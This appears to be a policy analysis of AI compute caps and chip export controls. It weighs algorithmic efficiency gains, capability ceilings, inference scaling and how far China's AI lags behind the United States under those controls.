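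Patel and Han ran the experiment that Gundlach and colleagues had left out. They trained small models, using up to 10^19 operations, on every combination of seven model designs and seven public datasets, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. They found a 12-fold efficiency gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better designs. When they changed both together, efficiency grew 1.57× a year, about half the usual estimate. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already argued that data matters most, although Millidge thinks new algorithms had begun to contribute more again by 2025.

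If progress comes mainly from data, a compute cap slows it less, since a company can pay experts to write better training material without using much compute. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones can also learn from mediocre text. The gains from filtering might then shrink with scale while the gains from better designs grow.

There are good reasons not to rely on these slower rates. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude. Their study stops in 2023, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. Neither they nor Patel and Han tested reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress of the last two years. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at scale, because a model must sometimes succeed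 at a task before it can be rewarded, but nobody has measured this well.

Ho adds that models improved considerably in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if efficiency depends mainly on scale. Scher's comparison of two Chinese models supports this. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on most tests. At that pace, training efficiency would improve about 40× in a year.

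The low estimates mostly describe small models on easy tests, while the high ones describe recent models near the frontier. A government setting a cap near today's largest runs should plan for efficiency gains closer to the high estimates. If gains turned out to be slower, the cap would last longer than expected.

### How much compute it takes to invent a better method

A cap could also slow progress by depriving researchers of the compute they need for experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI examined how much they have needed in the past. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about indefinite pauses.) He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's open model Llama 3, and estimated the operations and hardware that the inventors of each one used in their original paper.

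Many algorithmic innovations took surprisingly little compute to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested without training a whole model. These may still need a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a way of spreading training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

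Barnett then found that about half of the 36 innovations would have been possible if researchers could have used no more operations than it took to train GPT-2. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. That limit is severe, since even the MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

The effect on g depends on which half of the innovations is lost. If the lost innovations were worth as much as the others, g would fall to its square root, from 3× to about 1.7× a year, and the catch-up times would double. If they were minor, little would change. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and he expects the same of American export controls.

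His figures leave out failed experiments and later work to confirm that a method works in large models, so the inventors probably used considerably more compute than he counts. But people with little compute would also use it more carefully, and might look for methods that suit small models. Among innovations that take a meaningful number of operations to develop, the number required has grown about 2.5× a year. If that continues, the typical one in 2028 will need 10^24 operations, the threshold above which the MIRI draft bans training.

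Barnett's results seem to contradict those of Gundlach and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. A strict compute cap in 2017 would not have stopped anyone from inventing the Transformer, but it would have stopped them from discovering how much better it gets at scale, and from benefiting even if they had guessed that it would. Those unused gains would add to the overhang.

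### When AI does the research

All of these estimates describe a period when people did most of the research. During a pause on training, companies could use their existing models as researchers. If this worked, g would rise while the cap stayed the same. If g were 3× in the first year and 20× a year after that, a group with 1% of the leaders' compute would catch up in about 2.2 years, instead of 4.2 at a constant 3×, provided the new methods reached it.

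Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up the programming involved in this work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Patel and Han relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could be especially good at improving data, because they can train small models on different datasets and compare the results.

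Whether efficiency gains would speed up further gains depends on how hard the next improvement is to find. Economists and AI researchers describe this with a number r, defined so that doubling all the research effort ever put into AI multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, better AI does enough extra research to make each round of progress faster than the last. If r is below 1, progress slows down again. Ho reports that estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Replacing the old figure of a 3× efficiency gain per year with his 10× raises the estimates, but allowing for gains that came only from larger training runs lowers them.

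*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow such an acceleration but not stop it. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell raises a different obstacle, the need for millions of automated researchers to divide up their work and combine the results.

Ho thinks limited compute will probably prevent a runaway acceleration, and a cap on training would make one even less likely. But he gives about a 15% chance that full automation of AI research would make training 100,000 times as efficient within a year. At that rate, a group with 1% of the leaders' compute would catch up in less than five months. This possibility is a stronger argument for restricting research during a pause than the 3× yearly gain on which the MIRI draft bases its restrictions.

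## Does a ceiling change the way efficiency gains weaken the limits?

If capabilities level off, developers can still find ways to build equally good models with less compute. A ceiling would therefore leave small developers' progress mostly unchanged, while the leaders would lose much of their advantage.

### Two effects of better efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) measures efficiency by how good a model a developer gets for a given amount of money, which reflects both better algorithms and cheaper chips. Training a program to label the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

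As efficiency rises, training a model with a given ability costs less, so more people can afford to do it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model than before. Small developers can then do what only the leaders could do a few years earlier, but by that time the leaders have more capable models.

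This simple picture assumes that everyone learns about new methods at once, that nobody changes their spending, and that people use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax all three assumptions. Leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep many of their methods secret, which widens their lead. If a leader publishes a model's weights, others catch up to that model immediately.

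A performance ceiling weakens the performance effect and leaves the access effect unchanged. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so they have had almost no room to improve since, and anyone can now match the leaders. A ceiling can also be practical. If a device only has to recognize a fixed list of spoken commands, a larger vocabulary won't make it more useful. But these are narrow tasks, and Pilz and colleagues cite research suggesting that most uses of AI were still far from any technical ceiling.

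### Two developers, with and without a ceiling

Suppose one developer has 100 times as much compute as another, neither buys more, and both learn about every new method at the same time. On some scale of ability, the leader's model scores 90 and the follower's scores 60. Assume that each tenfold gain in effective compute adds 15 points without a ceiling, and halves the remaining distance to the ceiling if there is one at 100.

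| Efficiency gain | Leader, no ceiling | Follower, no ceiling | Leader, ceiling of 100 | Follower, ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| 10× | 105 | 75 | 95 | 80 |
| 100× | 120 | 90 | 97.5 | 90 |
| 1,000× | 135 | 105 | 98.75 | 95 |

Without a ceiling, the gap stays at 30 points forever. With one, it shrinks to 7.5 points after a 100-fold gain and keeps shrinking.

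Now suppose a model with a score of 90 can help someone make a biological weapon. The leader has such a model from the start. The follower gets one after a 100-fold efficiency gain, which takes 4.2 years if efficiency improves 3× a year. The ceiling affects how far ahead the leader is by then, but not when the follower gets the model.

The same is true of any ability below the ceiling. At a given rate of efficiency gains, the date a developer reaches it depends only on how much compute the ability takes and how much the developer can afford, not on what larger runs could achieve. In the table, the follower passes a score of 80 sooner with a ceiling, but only because the two curves assign different amounts of compute to that score. Nobody ever reaches an ability above the ceiling.

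A ceiling could still shift the date indirectly. Companies that can't improve their models further might assign their researchers to cutting costs, which would speed up efficiency gains. They might also lay the researchers off, which would slow the gains down. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

The leader's advantage matters for safety because the leader can use it for defense. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the best models could find software flaws before weaker models exploit them. Near a ceiling, the leader no longer has a much better model, though it can still run more copies than an attacker. Whether running more copies is enough for defense depends on the type of attack. For example, even an excellent model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly worse model.

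A pause that freezes the leading models works like an artificial ceiling. Groups outside the pause still match each of those models' abilities on the same date they would have without it, but defenders who obey the pause don't have a better model by then.

### Will small models catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, predict that small developers will catch up even without a ceiling on ability. They compare a leader whose spending on training grows about 3.6× a year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000, which bought roughly 10^20 operations at the start. For both, algorithms improve 2.8× a year and chips 1.4×. Prediction error follows the scaling law

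L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155),

where C is effective compute. Each tenfold increase in C removes 30% of the error above the floor of 1.7. This resembles the ceiling in the toy example, except that the leader also keeps buying more compute.

With these numbers, the gap in error widens for 3.3 years, peaks at about 0.20, and falls to 0.09 by year 10 and 0.01 by year 20. In year 10 the leader spends about $340 million on a training run and gets a model that predicts text only slightly better than the $1,000 one. At the same growth rate, the leader would spend over $100 trillion in year 20, close to a year of world output, so its spending would have to stop growing well before then. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap changes little if spending growth slows or stops after five years.

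But the meek developer's delay, which is the relevant measure for predicting when a dangerous ability will spread, gets longer even as the gap in error shrinks. The leader's effective compute grows 14× a year and the meek developer's only 3.9×, so the meek developer matches the leader's year-5 model in year 9.7 and the leader's year-10 model in year 19.3. The delay grows from 4.7 years to 9.3.

A small gap in error can also mean a large gap in ability, as GPT-3's sudden jump in arithmetic showed. Gundlach and colleagues convert error into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and find that the two developers still converge, though more slowly on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. But the researchers concede that a slightly better model can win far more often in a contest.

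The most doubtful assumption is that models only learn to predict a fixed body of human text. The 1.7 in the formula reflects how unpredictable that text is and doesn't measure the limit of what AI could do. Models that learn by reinforcement or from data they generate can acquire skills that people don't have, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for such models. Given the mathematical proofs AI produced in 2026, this looks like a serious gap in the argument.

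The paper's own data gives mixed support for convergence. Among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to use, the best has been catching up with the best model at any price. But in a comparison by number of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seems to be constant or growing. The case for convergence is therefore stronger for people who use models than for those who train them.

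Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting total compute may not keep frontier abilities from spreading, and that governments should use the "governance window" while a few large developers are still far ahead. The window for any ability lasts from when the leader gets that ability until small developers do. Near a ceiling, the window for the last dangerous ability still closes when it otherwise would, and no new window opens after it.

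### How little compute could training take?

An efficiency limit is the least training compute needed to reach a given ability with any algorithm. It is separate from a capability ceiling. AI might level off near today's best models, yet someday need so little compute that it could be trained on a laptop. Or superintelligence might be possible but always require an enormous data center. A compute limit would work much better in the second case, even though the ceiling is higher.

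Estimates of the efficiency limit usually start from the brain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts the brain's computation at 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 operations over 30 years of learning (about 10^9 seconds). The paper assumes that the first AI able to take over all AI research will take 10^28 operations to train and will do as much useful research per operation as a person's brain. On those assumptions, training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Forethought allows for a gain of between 100 and a million times.

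Human learning could itself be improved on. Forethought's guesses include:

- a gain of 10 to 100,000 times from more data, since people take in very little for the size of their brains
- a gain of 3 to 300 times from better teaching material
- a gain of 3 to 100 times from escaping biological constraints, such as slow signals between distant parts of the brain

Forethought estimates that efficiency could rise by another factor of 10^4 to 10^10 beyond human learning, after reducing the total because some of these gains may overlap. Including the first step, the combined gain is a factor of 10^6 to 10^16. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note that partly relies on the same estimates, gives about 10^12.

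These figures describe how much better a model could get with the same training compute. A compute threshold depends on how little compute the same model could need, so subtracting the figures from it would be a mistake. Forethought thinks there is much less room for the second kind of gain. Cutting 10^28 operations by a factor of 10^16 would leave only 10^12, which is roughly what a model the size of GPT-4 uses to produce a single token and too few to train a human-level AI.

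Even the less extreme figures are mostly guesswork. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of its authors said he had asked various people to guess the possible gains and had others review the results. He accepted that the true uncertainty is far larger than the paper's range. The largest measured improvement Forethought mentions is about 100-fold over three years, for GPT-2-level models. Estimates based on the brain also differ. Byrnes's guess about the gaming card implies about 10^20 operations for a human-level AI, one ten-thousandth of Forethought's figure for human learning.

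### When a threshold never goes out of date

Suppose a dangerous ability takes C operations today and can never take fewer than M. A threshold below M will catch every model trained to have that ability, however good algorithms become. A threshold T between M and C starts to miss such models after

ln(C/T)/ln(g) years,

where g is the yearly efficiency gain. The following table uses C = 10^27 and g = 3.

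| Threshold | If the ability always takes at least 2 × 10^24 | If it could take as little as 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (California, New York) | Fails after 2.1 years | Fails after 2.1 years |
| 10^25 (European Union) | Fails after 4.2 years | Fails after 4.2 years |
| 10^24 (MIRI draft's ban) | Never fails | Fails after 6.3 years |
| 10^22 (MIRI draft's permission rule) | Never fails | Fails after 10.5 years |

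Efficiency gains would probably slow as they approached the limit, so the longer periods may be underestimates. The formula doesn't include a ceiling on capability. If human learning is about as efficient as learning can be, human-level AI will always take around 10^24 operations, and the MIRI draft sets its ban at about the right level. If Byrnes is right, even the draft's lower threshold, above which training requires permission, is 100 times too high.

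Cheaper chips can make even a valid threshold hard to enforce. At Epoch AI's rate, the price of a run of 10^24 operations falls tenfold about every six years. Forethought reports an estimate that chips of the current kind could become about 200 times as energy efficient. New kinds of chip might raise the total gain to about a millionfold before reaching a physical limit on the energy needed to erase information.

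A ceiling changes what a threshold catches. Without a ceiling, the leaders keep enlarging their training runs to get better models, so a fixed threshold still catches the models in which new dangers first appear, though it misses more and more of those with older dangers. If there is a ceiling and reaching it takes 10^27 operations today, then at g = 3 it will take less than 10^26 after 2.1 years. Developers could then build the most capable AI possible without crossing California's threshold of 10^26, though some might still cross it to make models that are cheaper to run.

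### More computation after training

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it do more computation on each task. It might reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. This is called inference scaling, and a threshold based on training compute doesn't include the extra computation.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that ten times as much inference helps about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. If every tenfold increase helped that much, 10,000 times as much inference would be worth between 81 and 10,000 times as much pre-training. In Ord's example, which falls within this range, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference might perform like one trained with 10^27. That model would be well under the European threshold but might be as capable as one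 well over California's.

AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, shows how large the effect can be. When it picked moves without looking ahead, it had a rating of 3,055, about as good as a professional. When the same network searched through possible continuations, its rating was 5,185, far above any human player's.

Unlike training, inference requires computation for every task. If each answer takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. This would make it expensive to replace a large workforce with AI, but would barely hinder someone who needed a few very good answers about how to make a weapon. Ord also expects chip controls to become less effective, because inference can be spread across many ordinary data centers where governments are less likely to notice it.

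Ord notes that the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten, although companies keep finding ways to raise that limit. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) adds that the improvement usually applies only to the task at hand, and that more computation can eventually become redundant or make results unstable.

For some dangerous abilities, though, performance levels off only at large token budgets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on narrow hacking tasks and found that they succeeded more often when they could use more tokens. About 8% of the tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. The latest models were still improving beyond 100 million. On a set of software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

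The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the same extra computation did not improve results on medical questions, where every model reached its best score within the standard budget. More computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack on a computer system. Training compute is therefore an especially poor guide to hacking ability. Tests can miss that ability too. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and its partner Irregular conclude that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

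The Decoder also reports that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) offers an explanation for differences like this. A model that is too weak for a task mostly repeats its failures, and one that already solves nearly everything has little left to gain. Extra inference helps most when a model can find the right answer but doesn't do so reliably. A developer therefore can't take just any small model and make up for its poor training with inference.

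Companies can also use inference during training, by running a model at length on many problems and then training its successor on the best results. European rules count this computation toward the training total, so it doesn't get around the threshold. But Ord points out that the threshold triggers oversight only once a model goes on the European market. A company could use the method to make its internal models much more capable without anyone outside knowing.

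### Which ceiling makes inference scaling worse for thresholds?

Suppose a compute threshold lies between the two developers who started with scores of 90 and 60, so it covers only the leader. Both now use enough extra inference to match a 100-fold increase in training compute. Without a ceiling, they score 120 and 90, and the threshold still covers a system that is far ahead. With a ceiling of 100, they score 97.5 and 90, so regulators are closely watching one of two nearly equal systems and ignoring the other.

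Inference scaling therefore weakens a training threshold more under a low ceiling. Ord argues that thresholds are still worth keeping because the most capable systems will probably use a lot of both training and inference compute. That is a good argument while abilities keep rising, but it gets weaker as models become similarly capable near a ceiling.

A compute cap is supposed to keep everyone below some level of AI capability, and it fails if extra inference lifts a permitted model above that level. The failure is much worse under a high ceiling, where the model may be able to do AI research that leads to superintelligence. Under a low ceiling, it gives people another model about as dangerous as those already in use.

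Ord suggests two ways to repair thresholds. Regulators could add a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations of pre-training, for models trained to use a lot of inference. This would cover many more models and make the rules more complicated. Regulators could also rely on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. Ord thinks European law already allows this, while California's would have to change. Such tests would be easier to maintain under a low ceiling, because the list of dangerous abilities would stop growing. But they can't replace a cap, because a model has to be trained before it can be tested.

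## What have chip export controls achieved so far?

Of these limits, only chip export controls have restricted anyone's compute on a large scale. Since October 2022, the United States has limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China now has far less computing power than the United States, but its best public models trail the American ones by only a few months.

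### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The US government has been tightening controls on China's access to advanced semiconductors since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The rules of October 7, 2022 went much further by requiring a license to send China either equipment for making advanced chips or the chips that developers used for the largest training runs, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. Officials would refuse most applications. Nvidia designed slower versions for the Chinese market that stayed within the limits, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, extended the controls to those versions in October 2023. In December 2024, BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

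US export policy reversed several times over the next two years. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, describes the rule as requiring licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

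BIS put that decision into effect with a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15. Officials now review export applications for chips up to about the H200's level case by case instead of presuming denial. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay chips for American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

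In November 2026 the government tightened the controls again to stop Chinese companies from getting around them by renting chips in other countries' data centers (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

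"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the rate of use the MIRI draft assumes, that many chips would take about two weeks to reach 10^24 operations and four years to reach 10^26. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips for experiments and medium-sized models.

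As of December 2026, Chinese buyers still cannot buy Nvidia's best chips, and H200 sales to them need case-by-case approval. Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a license.

### The gap in computing power

Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records can be used to estimate where they go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of the AI compute added since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. Using the same data, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its chips are weaker on average.

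The largest Chinese and American sites differ even more. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that a campus in Inner Mongolia, probably among the largest in China, has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. They estimated the campus's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then inferred which chips it probably holds from Huawei's sales. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

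These figures understate the compute available to Chinese developers, who have also used smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of an implied national total of around two million. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post estimate that Chinese use of foreign clouds equals one million H100s in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is 12 times the capacity of Horinger. The forecast predates the November rule.

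### The gap in capability

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. It scored 337, compared with 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

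Other measurements show somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A Mozilla report gives the same figure for Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so private tests probably measure ability on new problems better.

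The measured gap can also change within weeks. On another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi scored 55 at its launch in October, ahead of three leading American models and three points behind the best, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By December 4 it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer American models account for at least some of the change, though Artificial Analysis also revises the index's tests from time to time. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the real gap is wider if American companies keep better models to themselves for longer than Chinese companies do.

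### Why a large compute gap becomes a short delay

Much of the difference is simple arithmetic. If both countries use equally good methods and their compute grows at the same rate, the follower reaches each level of effective compute

L = ln(1/s)/ln(gk) years

after the leader. Here s is again the follower's share of the leader's compute and g the yearly efficiency gain, while k is the yearly growth in the compute of the largest runs. With k = 5, Epoch AI's figure, the lags are:

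| Follower's share of the leader's compute | Lag if g = 3 | Lag if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
| 28% | 5.6 months | 3.9 months |
| 14% | 8.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 7% | 11.8 months | 8.2 months |

China has 10% of the world's compute and the United States has 72%, roughly a sevenfold gap. This would put China only six to nine months behind, because the leaders' effective compute has grown about sevenfold over that period.

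The lags on private benchmarks roughly match this prediction, but the lags on public benchmarks are shorter. Smuggling and renting explain part of the difference. If the total of two million H100-equivalents is about right, the rented million raised the compute available to Chinese developers by at most half, which would shorten the lag by one or two months.

Distillation probably explains more. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) lists the outputs of American models, along with smuggled and rented chips, as the three things that kept Chinese companies close behind. A company that distills a better model gets some of the benefit of the compute used to build it without buying that compute.

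Chinese companies also have excellent researchers, since China's universities train a large share of the people who work in the field, and scarce chips give those researchers a strong reason to economize on computation. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes a move toward models that need less of it. According to 4o4-ai's summary of Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, was surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead given how much more compute their makers have. He thinks open-model companies are very good at keeping up on established benchmarks, but that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

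### What the controls can take credit for

The evidence is strongest for Huawei's chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and attributes this to export controls blocking its most important ways to catch up. Huawei can't get the most advanced manufacturing and is short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

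The controls' effect on the overall gap between the two countries is harder to isolate. American companies have spent so much on data centers that Chinese companies could not have matched them even without the controls. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese government has also held back chip imports. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale purchases. Those chips could have raised the compute in China by roughly 30%.

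It is even less certain how much the controls have held back Chinese models. Amazon can buy all the American chips it can pay for, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when its weights were released on December 1, much further behind than Kimi. A company's skill and priorities can evidently matter as much as its access to hardware. Without the controls, Chinese models might have been level with American ones, or only a month or two closer than they are, and nobody can observe which.

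If rented chips were important, the November rule should widen the American lead in 2027. Parekh expects the lead to reach about nine months, up from three to six. But a wider lead would be hard to attribute to the rule alone, because American companies moved against distillation in the same month and the government also acted against smuggling.

### Lost sales, Chinese chips and mistrust

American companies and their partners lose business. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). Some of that money may still arrive later if the data centers get licenses or find other customers.

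The controls have also given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have made limited progress toward their goals while clearly speeding up China's drive for self-reliance. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply. Without the controls, Chinese buyers might have preferred Nvidia, whose software is more reliable and better documented than its Chinese competitors'.

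How serious this is depends on whether Chinese firms can expand production. They bought $38 billion of advanced chipmaking equipment in a year, according to a US House committee cited by GuruFocus. Japanese and Dutch companies could sell equipment that American companies could not. Sales to China made up nearly 39% of the five leading toolmakers' revenue, which is a strong commercial reason not to close that gap. McGuire (2025), a former White House official, told Congress that controls on this equipment are among the most powerful measures available to the United States. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes an April 2026 bill that would tighten these controls and bring allies' rules into line with them.

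If Chinese chip production stays small, loosening export controls makes a big difference to how much AI computing power China has. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Supporters of sales could answer that Nvidia chips keep China dependent on a foreign supplier. The stockpile in Hong Kong suggests that the Chinese government also sees this dependence and wants to avoid it.

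The controls hurt the prospects for a pause most by creating mistrust. A treaty like the MIRI draft needs Chinese consent, and for four years the United States has used limits on compute to stay ahead of China. The January 2026 rule cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority". Chinese officials have good reason to suspect that a proposal for joint limits has the same purpose. However, the controls also mean that the United States could offer China more chips in return for inspections, though that offer loses value as Huawei's output grows.

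### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

The United States already restricted exports of fast computers in the 1990s, partly because they could help other countries design nuclear weapons. It measured their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. At the start of the decade, the threshold for a supercomputer was 195 MTOPS. The Clinton administration raised it to 1,500 in 1994. From 1996, civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia could import computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual license, while military buyers there needed one above 2,000.

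Ordinary computers soon became fast enough to fall under the limits, including Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop in 1999. The government raised the civilian limit to 12,300 MTOPS that year, to 28,000 in 2000, to 85,000 in 2001 and to 190,000 in 2002. The 2002 limit was 27 times the limit six years earlier, which is a doubling about every 15 months. Congress's auditors concluded in December 2000 that the system was ineffective, largely because buyers could link many permitted machines into one powerful cluster. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

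This history is good evidence that a fixed limit goes out of date. Anyone who sets a performance limit for AI chips will face the same pressure, and BIS's 2023 rules already covered Nvidia's fastest gaming card. The history also shows that rules for single machines miss clusters. The November 2026 rule avoids this mistake by adding up the compute of linked data centers.

The failure of the 1990s limit on computer exports is not strong evidence that controls on AI chips must fail. Many companies made the processors of the 1990s and sold them to millions of households, so no government could hope to keep them from a determined buyer. Stanford HAI (2026) notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Today's controls also cover the equipment needed to build a rival to TSMC, whereas the 1990s limit on finished computers did little to slow the spread of faster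 processors.

The purpose of the controls has also changed, from preventing weapons calculations to preserving a lead. Because a weapons calculation takes a fixed amount of computing, a control meant to prevent it fails permanently once a desktop computer can do the calculation. A control meant to preserve a lead can succeed even while the rival improves, as long as the leader improves as fast. The history of the MTOPS controls is therefore a stronger warning about trying to deny China a particular dangerous capability than about trying to keep it six months behind.

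### What a lead is worth under a high ceiling

If superintelligence is reachable, a few months could decide who builds it first and how carefully. A leader can stop to test a system without losing its place, but a follower three months behind that kept up its pace would catch up in three months. That is half the six months that Scher and colleagues allowed for a pause by the United States alone. Tighter controls could add a few months, but not the years that some safety researchers ask for, and the lead won't improve safety if American companies use it only to go faster.

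The difference in compute may matter more once AI does most AI research. A country with seven times as many chips could run about seven times as many automated researchers, and its lead in capability might then grow toward its lead in hardware. Distillation would help the follower less if the leader kept its best models private. The current lag of a few months may therefore understate how much the controls would help when they matter most.

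The concentrated chip supply chain could matter more than the lead, because it would make a future agreement easier to verify. Almost all leading chips come from one company, so inspectors could start from a fairly complete count, which would be much harder to get if dozens of factories made them. Epoch AI's estimates show that outsiders can already learn a lot from customs records and satellite images, but they still miss a lot. The low estimate for smuggling is 290,000 chips, while supporters of the MIRI draft worry about hidden clusters of only 1,000. Foreigners also can't easily count the chips that Huawei makes. Controls on chipmaking equipment help to keep Huawei's supply chain small, so they may be more valuable to a later agreement than the limits on chips, which have received most of the attention.

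### What chips are worth under a low ceiling

If capabilities level off, China's models will catch up, probably within about a year, judging by current lags. The controls will then have no capability lead left to preserve.

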